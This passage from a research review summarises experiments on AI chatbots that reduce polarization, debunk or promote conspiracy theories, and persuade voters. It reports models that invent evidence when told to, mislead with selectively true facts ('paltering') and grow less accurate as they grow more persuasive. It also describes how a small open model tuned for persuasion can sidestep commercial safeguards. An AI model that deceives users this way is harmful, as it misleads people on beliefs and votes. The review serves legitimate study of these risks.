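In the third design, a chatbot replaces the human opponent. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 US adults in early 2025. Participants gave their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy. A chatbot then argued against each person's most extreme view. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

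One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged the participant's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. The control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters. The first experiment also included a third version that was receptive but asked no questions.

Across both experiments combined, the blunt chatbot and the attentive one each moved people about 0.3 SD closer to the middle of the scale than the control group, so attentiveness made no difference to how extreme their views were. In the first experiment alone, the differences in extremity could have been due to chance.

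Participants who had talked to the attentive chatbot felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them than the control group did (by 0.23 SD) and than those who had talked to the blunt chatbot did (by 0.55 SD). They were also more open to new information on the issue, and more willing to talk to a human opponent than those who had talked to the blunt chatbot. But when participants in the second experiment replied to another person's opinion on a new topic, the groups were equally receptive. Hruschka and Appel measured the effects right after the conversation, so it is unclear how long any changes lasted.

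Unlike the assistant in the gun experiment, this chatbot persuades people, and they can adopt a less extreme view without learning why real opponents believe what they do.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of a conversation partner's party and opinion separately. In the experiment, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that posed as a member of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Polarization was the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed, talking to a member of the other party who agreed narrowed the gap the most, by 5.3 points from an average of 47.5. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, but mostly because people felt colder towards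 their own party, so a fall in polarization doesn't always mean that people feel warmer towards the other side.

An opponent who disagreed seemed to help too, but that effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. None of the conversations changed people's own opinions much. At least a month later, only one effect remained. People who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw a larger distance between their own position and their party's.

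Another problem is that participants who talked with an agreeable imaginary opponent came to think the other party's members were closer to their own position on the issue. That may correct an exaggerated idea of the divide, but a chatbot instructed to agree is not evidence of what the other party thinks.

### Use outside the laboratory

Tessler and colleagues also ran what they called a virtual citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly brings together a representative group of residents to discuss public questions, usually after hearing from experts. Their 200 participants matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. They heard no expert testimony and had no power to make decisions. Agreement within groups rose, as it had before.

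Separate groups also moved in the same direction on five questions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The team found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and the direction in which groups moved, so there was no clear sign that a slanted machine had caused the shifts. The machine does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing on it.

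From April to July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace in a process that combined LLMs, online group dialogues and a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. This shows that such tools can function during a war, but there was no comparison group to isolate what AI added, and the participants already worked for peace, so the wider public might respond differently.

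Participants may also behave differently when real power is at stake. The Habermas Machine's designers point out in an essay that it assumes people state their views sincerely, but someone who learned how it worked could exaggerate to shift the statement towards their own position. The use of AI may also deter people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They were responding to a description and had not tried such a system. Micah Weinberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026, expects AI to make good discussion possible among tens of thousands of people, but argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern it.

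### Agreement on a text without understanding

Ruth and Omar could both sign the statement "the wall must be safe and the tree matters" without Ruth knowing about Omar's late wife or Omar knowing about Ruth's fear for her children. Some critics think this problem is built into the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that a system which searches for the most acceptable text may undermine people's freedom to work out their own positions together. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy embedded in the machine. On this view, what the machine maximises and how it counts preferences reflect a theory of what discussion is for.

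The designers reply that people can find "common ground" without sharing an opinion. They can accept a set of points for the sake of the conversation, or agree on a statement that says where the group agrees and where it disagrees. People may also endorse a text because they think the process was fair. In surveys after the discussions, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

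This is a good answer to the charge that the machine forces people to agree, but it doesn't show that they understand each other. In 60% of discussions, participants reported that their view had not changed, which means many of them endorsed a statement without moving towards it. Groups whose members read each other's opinions directly did not converge, but those members may have learned more about each other's reasons than people who saw only the machine's synthesis. Asking people in both kinds of group to state their opponents' reasons would help to show which understood each other better.

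### Losing practice at disagreement

Another objection is that friction is useful. Someone who has to find words for an opponent's view, sit through an awkward silence or apologise for a harsh remark gets practice at handling conflict, and may earn the other person's trust. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical results of Tessler and colleagues but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The designers partly agree, acknowledging that private, written mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, and that a policy everyone accepted on paper may fail if the people carrying it out don't trust each other.

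More than 1,000 citizens' assemblies have been held worldwide, and DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* treats better deliberation skills as one of their main benefits. On this view, AI can help or harm depending on which task it takes over. DemocracyNext warns against AI that drafts participants' contributions or weighs competing views for them, but welcomes live translation and captions, which let more people take part themselves. The rewording assistant in the gun experiment falls in between, since people wrote their own messages first and could reject every suggestion.

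Ordinary chatbots may challenge people even less, particularly when they take their user's side in a personal quarrel. *Designed to Agree* cites a study by the Collective Intelligence Project in which traditional social platforms were nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make users doubt their beliefs. The same respondents wanted to be challenged and corrected more.

One experiment suggests that an AI partner can interfere with useful effort. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on a political issue. Most argued with a chatbot, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Among people defending their own view, those with a chatbot reported understanding the other side's perspective better than the essay writers did, by 0.74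 SD. Among people arguing against their own view, the chatbot group reported understanding it 0.53 SD less well. Building the opposing case alone may have made people think harder about it, while the chatbot's replies may have distracted them. The essay groups were small, so these differences are imprecise, and across all conditions the chatbot had no overall advantage in reducing hostility.

When people had to defend the opposing view, a cooperative discussion with the chatbot reduced their hostility by 0.26 SD more than a competitive debate did. A small bonus for arguing well did not reduce hostility but did raise their reported understanding of the other side.

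AI can also help people prepare for a disagreement without taking part in it. In an experiment with 1,173 Americans, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), some participants first talked through their own views with a chatbot that asked questions without steering them, then argued in small groups without it. Their discussions scored 0.31 SD higher on a standard index of quality than those of groups that had not reflected beforehand, and 0.27 SD higher than those of groups whose members had reflected alone. The gain was largest where members disagreed, and participants who had used the chatbot reported a deeper understanding of their opponents' reasons.

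## Correcting false beliefs through conversation

A mediator that doesn't check facts, such as the Habermas Machine, can help a group agree on something false. Other researchers have used chatbots to make beliefs more accurate, starting with belief in conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation of about eight minutes weakened belief in such theories for at least two months. Many psychologists had thought it almost impossible to argue people out of them. Later experiments found that most of the effect came from facts and evidence, and that a chatbot can also use facts, real or invented, to make people believe conspiracy theories.

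### How the conversations ran

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had rarely seen evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing. Someone who thinks the US government planned the 9/11 attacks may know dozens of details about the collapse of the towers, and few friends could respond to them all. By contrast, one common view is that people hold such theories because they satisfy a need, such as a wish for certainty or to feel unique, in which case evidence should do little to change their minds.

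The two main experiments included 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The model then received the person's reasons and rating, and an instruction to talk them out of the theory. If someone wrote that jet fuel burns too cool to melt steel, the model could reply that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of messages, they rated the sentence again. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

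Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in the other. The often-quoted 20% is the drop as a share of the starting level of belief, not the share of believers who gave up the theory. In the experiment with the larger effect, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most of the others still believed the theory, but less confidently.

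Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound. Some people didn't reply, but even if all of them had returned to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, and their belief in it didn't fall. This is reassuring, because a chatbot that weakened true beliefs along with false ones wouldn't help accuracy, but there were too few of these participants for a precise estimate.

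Participants also became slightly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed. They said they would be more likely to unfollow accounts that promoted their old theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their beliefs had become more accurate, but there is little sign that they would better understand people who still believed the theory.

### Why the conversations work

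The model's facts are only one possible reason for the effect. People might also defer to a machine because it seems neutral, relax because it is patient and friendly, or be worn down by its long replies. The method of measuring belief might have exaggerated the change. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose initial belief averaged about 82 out of 100.

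| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| The sentence participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
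| AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the original. The model's replies in that version still described the theory as false, but then used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as requests to think of the victims of 9/11 and those who tried to rescue them. They contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

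A second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether people needed a conversation at all. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, by 11.8 points after a single message that answered the person's stated reasons, and by 1.4 points in the control group. The single message therefore kept about four fifths of the effect:

(11.8 − 1.4) / (14.6 − 1.4) ≈ 0.79.

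The uncertainty around this figure runs from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may add a good deal or nothing.

The other features may also matter a little. With 127 to 164 people in most groups, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect. If friendliness added 2 points, the researchers would probably have missed it. The version without evidence removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so we can't tell from it which of them matters most.

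Still, the result fits Hruschka and Appel's experiments on political arguments, in which an attentive chatbot made people feel warmer towards opponents but moderated their opinions no more than a blunt one did. Experiments on voting (see the next section) also suggest that it is mainly the facts that change people's minds. If so, a well-informed person should be as persuasive as a chatbot. *Just the Facts* cites an experiment in which believers changed their minds about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert. The chatbot's advantage is that it can respond to almost any theory, while a human expert usually knows about only a few.

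People who are already looking for the facts may gain less from talking to a chatbot. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people in the UK learned as much about politics from searching the internet as from a chatbot. Most of the conspiracy experiments compared the chatbot with an irrelevant chat, which is easier to outperform than a search. A chatbot probably helps most when people would not have looked for counterevidence or known what to search for.

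### When few facts are available

Much less evidence is available for debunking conspiracy theories in the days after an assassination attempt than for debunking those about 9/11. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were 472 and 1,042 Americans, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of the event. Some discussed those views with one of Google's Gemini models, some read a list of 15 facts with sources, and the rest had a chat about an unrelated topic.

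In the Trump experiment, the conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points more than the irrelevant chat and 5.6 points more than the list of facts. In the Kirk experiment, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. These effects are smaller than those for older theories, but they suggest that people benefit from having the facts connected to their own reasons for believing.

Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, Gemini relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on asking questions, recommending credible sources and urging people to wait until more was known. This mainly helps people calibrate their confidence. Someone who is 90% sure, a week after a shooting, that the government staged it needs to learn that nobody has good grounds for such confidence. The conversation didn't raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump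 shooting, perhaps because there was hardly any explanation, but it raised trust in the official account of Kirk's death by 5 points compared with the irrelevant chat.

A debunking model can also get basic facts about recent events wrong. In 34 cases, the model wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because its training data ended before he died. The main analysis included these conversations, and removing them made no real difference to the immediate effects.

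The evidence that the scepticism carries over to later events is weak. When police found another gunman near Trump two months after the first attempt, participants who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth. But in the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church.

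### When a chatbot promotes the theory

If people respond to what look like relevant facts, a chatbot that invents facts might persuade them just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who put its probability between 25% and 75% could continue, which gave everyone similar room to move up or down. The researchers then randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model later rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

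In three of the experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. One used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, another used the standard GPT-4o, and the third used four newer models. In the remaining experiment, researchers instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information (a "truth constraint").

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
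|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the truth constraint, debunking was not consistently more effective than promoting. Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories than at debunking them, Gemini was better at debunking, and the two versions of GPT-4o did about equally well at both. The standard GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

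In the experiment without safeguards, large shifts in belief were more often towards the truth, a difference not visible in the averages. Debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion tended to convince many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it.

Participants nevertheless preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking version, and found it more informative and less adversarial. It also raised their trust in AI more. One likely reason is that everyone had chosen a theory they found partly credible, so the misleading chatbot agreed with what they already suspected.

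These experiments had no group that chatted about something else, but control groups in the earlier studies barely changed their beliefs. A bigger limitation is that all the participants were undecided, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic or make a firm believer more extreme.

### Truth constraints, refusals and corrections

The truth constraint cut the effect of promotion by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. The reduction came partly from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory but did not, often because it started setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the unconstrained standard model's effect.

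The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because Costello and colleagues recruited participants for this experiment separately, and these participants were about 11 years younger on average than those who had talked to the unconstrained model. But this doesn't affect the gap within the experiment, between a rise of 4.6 points and a fall of 11.0, because participants were randomly assigned.

A truth constraint in the system prompt also protects people only if the operator includes it, and someone who sets up a chatbot to spread a conspiracy theory will leave it out. Protection against that person has to come from the model's developer, as with GPT-5.2. Given the same permission to invent evidence as the other new models, it attempted to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed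 to mislead. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, so this resistance was not standard among leading models at the time. Developers have since released newer models, which the experiment did not test.

People can also recover from being misled. After the conversation, the researchers told participants in the promotion groups that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. One participant had been 49% sure that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft. That rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with made-up evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. In the experiment without safeguards, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level.

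This correction took place under ideal conditions. It came within minutes, everyone received it, and the correcting model could read the whole earlier conversation, including the promoter's secret instructions. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out, and a friend who tries to help won't know exactly what the chatbot said.

### Misleading people with true facts

An AI can also use accurate claims to create a false impression, which psychologists call "paltering". For each of the three GPT-4o experiments, Costello and colleagues took the conversations in which the model promoted a false belief and examined the quarter with the most accurate claims. Belief still rose by 10.7 points without safeguards, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 under the truth constraint.

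The tree-felling firm's chatbot could do this to Ruth. Suppose it points out that Omar's lime tree is five metres from her wall, that the crack is on the side facing the tree, and that it appeared after a dry summer, when roots draw a lot of water from the soil. All of this is true. Ruth began by thinking that the roots and the drain were equally likely to be the cause, which is odds of 1 to 1. If she considers each fact twice as likely if the roots are to blame, and treats the three as independent, she doubles the odds three times:

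1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

At odds of 8 to 1, she is 89% sure that the tree is to blame. But the chatbot has left out the damp patch next to the drain. If she thinks that patch would be ten times as likely with the drain to blame as with the tree to blame, the odds fall to 8 to 10, and her confidence drops to 44%.

Ruth mistakenly treated the three facts as a fair sample of the evidence. A chatbot that searches for anything suspicious about a tree will usually find three things, whether or not the suspicion is correct, so these three should barely change her mind. The same is true of conspiracy theories about large events, which leave behind so many documents, photographs and witnesses that some are bound to look odd.

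A fact-checker checking each of the chatbot's statements separately would find nothing to correct. To catch this kind of deception, a reader has to ask what the chatbot left out, which is hard for someone who used it because they didn't know the subject. A stricter truth constraint would have to cover the impression the whole answer leaves as well as each sentence.

### What people would share afterwards

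A false belief does more damage if the believer passes it on. In the experiment with four newer models, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it.

Debunking changed these posts much more than promotion did. After debunking, the share of participants who would publish something in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish something against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the share who would publish something in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and by 4 points with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the effect of debunking on posts was about three times that of promotion.

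Private beliefs showed no such asymmetry. The most likely explanation is that people worry about their reputation, so they hesitate to repeat in public something that might turn out to be false. Debunking discouraged people from sharing the theory even when it had not changed their private belief. If real posts follow the same pattern, chatbots that promote conspiracy theories will lead to fewer social media posts spreading them than their effect on beliefs would suggest, and the number of posts will be a poor guide to how many people the chatbots have convinced.

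However, the participants knew that nobody would see what they wrote. Real posts bring approval from friends and strangers, and in a community of believers, posting against the theory may take more courage than posting for it.

### Who takes part, and who doesn't

In these experiments, people talked to a debunking chatbot because researchers had recruited them for a survey, usually for pay. Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote in 2024 that it was "quite unlikely that all, or even many, entrenched believers" would choose to talk to one. Some of their participants did welcome the conversation once it started. One, who had discussed the Illuminati, told the AI that this was the first response they had ever received that made "real, logical, sense".

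The samples weren't made up of people eager for correction. Participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. But 56% had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over. More people quit when the subject was recent. In the Trump experiment by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 32 people dropped out of the debunking group, compared with 3 from the two comparison groups, which together were about the same size. The researchers counted those who left as unchanged and still found an effect. Outside a study, people who would want to leave such a conversation would probably never start one.

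Firm believers who stay also respond, though perhaps less than others. In the 2024 experiments, among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). *Just the Facts* found an effect of 9.8 points among people who considered their theory very important and 14.7 among the rest, but this difference could be due to chance. Belief fell by 7.3 points even among people who said that most or all of those close to them shared it.

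Conversations with AI reduced beliefs tied to prejudice, which might be harder to change, in a preregistered experiment supported by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The 1,224 participants all endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. According to ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief substantially more than either an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably.

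That is good evidence that facts can change such beliefs. But it leaves out people who organise around a theory, go to its events or earn a living from it. They could lose friends, and perhaps income, by changing their minds, and survey panels are a poor way to find them.

One way to reach people who wouldn't volunteer for a conversation is to bring the correction to them. The 2024 paper suggests AI-written answers to searches about conspiracy theories, and automated accounts that reply to people who post them. The replies would be a more personal version of the fact-checking notes that some platforms attach to posts. The success of the single message makes them more plausible, since they wouldn't require a conversation. But that message answered reasons the participant had just given, in a study they had agreed to join. An uninvited reply would often be based on a guess about the person's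 reasons, and their followers could see it.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that the more people trusted AI, the further their beliefs moved in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while the beliefs of frequent AI users moved less. Persuading the public to trust chatbots would therefore make corrections more effective but also make people easier to mislead.

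## How chatbots persuade, and how well

In the debunking experiments, chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts. The same is largely true on ordinary political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, where people can disagree without either side having its facts wrong. Chatbots change political opinions mainly by making many specific claims quickly. By 2026 they were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional fundraisers, at least in typed conversations. But some of their claims are false, and the methods that make a chatbot more persuasive often make it less accurate.

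### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with one of 19 LLMs for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. The most advanced of the models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, were available in May 2025. On average across the versions of the experiment, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than the control group did.

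The team then compared the changes that someone could make to build a more persuasive chatbot.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
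| Picking the most promising of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Post-training had the largest effects, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The researchers tried two methods of their own. The first, training models on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, barely helped. The second used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" that predicted how much each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3, or about a third. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were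 so similar that choosing the best one made little difference.

The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's own post-training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. They estimated that a hundred times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points.

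With the reward model's help, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A political group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using the leading commercial models, and so avoid their safeguards.

Personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Many people had feared a much larger effect after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had targeted individual voters in the UK's 2016 Brexit referendum and that year's US presidential election. Telling the model about a person's opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. This doesn't mean that an identical script for everyone would work as well, because even a chatbot without this information can respond to what the person types.

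### More claims, more mistakes

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions, and the results suggest how the persuasion works. A basic instruction told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use stories, to appeal to the listener's own moral values ("moral reframing"), or to draw out the listener's experiences before arguing ("deep canvassing"). The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, though they may work better when a person uses them.

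Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the chatbot versions they tested, and for 75% among commercial models. This is good evidence that claims matter, but the researchers randomly assigned the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use more facts could also change a reply's length or tone.

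An LLM with web search checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. When researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78% to 62%. That version's claims were also less accurate than those of its less persuasive predecessor, by 12.5 percentage points. One possible reason is that a model pushed to produce more evidence runs out of well-learned facts and generates less reliable claims.

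The team also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. People would therefore see about 16 accurate claims per conversation instead of 5, and about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

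Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, requiring a chatbot to say only true things made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Lying probably helped more there because few true facts support a false theory, while many support each side of a debate about the minimum wage.

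### Voters in three countries

Opinions about well-known politicians might be harder to change than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Voters rated which of two leading candidates they preferred on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for one candidate or the other. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

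| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups afterwards | Same gap when the chatbot avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (Harris or Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canada (Carney or Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

The gaps are between people whose chatbots argued for opposing sides, so a single chatbot would have moved voters by about half as much on average. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

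Much of the persuasive effect again came from using facts. In Canada and Poland, the effect shrank by more than half when researchers told the chatbot not to use facts. In Poland, removing personal information made no significant difference.

The effect in the US may have been smaller because voters already knew a lot about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Lin and colleagues also tested a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without extreme views, those who heard the case for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case for a no vote. Even strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more favourable than a control group after a chatbot argued for the measure.

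It is less clear how long the American effect lasted. When the researchers contacted voters again more than a month later, they estimated that about a third of the initial change remained, based on whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point. A direct comparison of the two groups put the figure at 26%, but the remaining difference between them was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

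In all three countries, the chatbot that argued for the more right-wing candidate was less accurate, by 22.5 points out of 100 in the US, about 6 in Poland and about 2 in Canada. Lin and colleagues checked the American result with 12 other models and found the same gap with every one. They also asked a balanced group of 801 Democrats and Republicans about a sample of 80 of the AI fact-checker's verdicts. On average, the group agreed with every verdict.

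Still, the fact-checker marked down one-sided opinions as well as false statements. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, partly because it was "subjective and heavily biased", and 0 to a similar passage about Trump's integrity. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the gap between candidates reflects imbalances in the information the models have, but the experiments can't separate this from differences between the candidates themselves.

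### Compared with campaign advertisements

Comparing a chatbot with an average advertisement from older research is risky because the participants and conditions differed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a more direct comparison, testing seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total.

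In the first experiment, some people watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These are increases in the share of people who supported the policy, so they aren't comparable with the average shifts in the experiments above.

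The chatbots also did better than the advertisement on the minimum wage, where they raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 points. But because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement. Chen and colleagues therefore used a result from an earlier study, which they adjusted to 5.9 points to account for differences between the two groups of participants.

Even the comparison on immigration isn't quite equal, because a typical conversation contained about 600 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can say in a minute. A campaign can also show a video to millions of people who never agreed to a discussion. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more than an advertisement when people receive them, but it doesn't show which would win more votes.

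Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for the immigration policy by 22.4 points and Grok 4 raised it by 18.8. Even Grok 4 raised support more than the video did.

Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked best for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In the first experiment it made no clear difference overall, but it reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. They conclude from both experiments that the instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models substantially less so. Some newer models may already use so many facts that asking for more only makes their replies harder to follow.

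### Against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were instructed to provide information.

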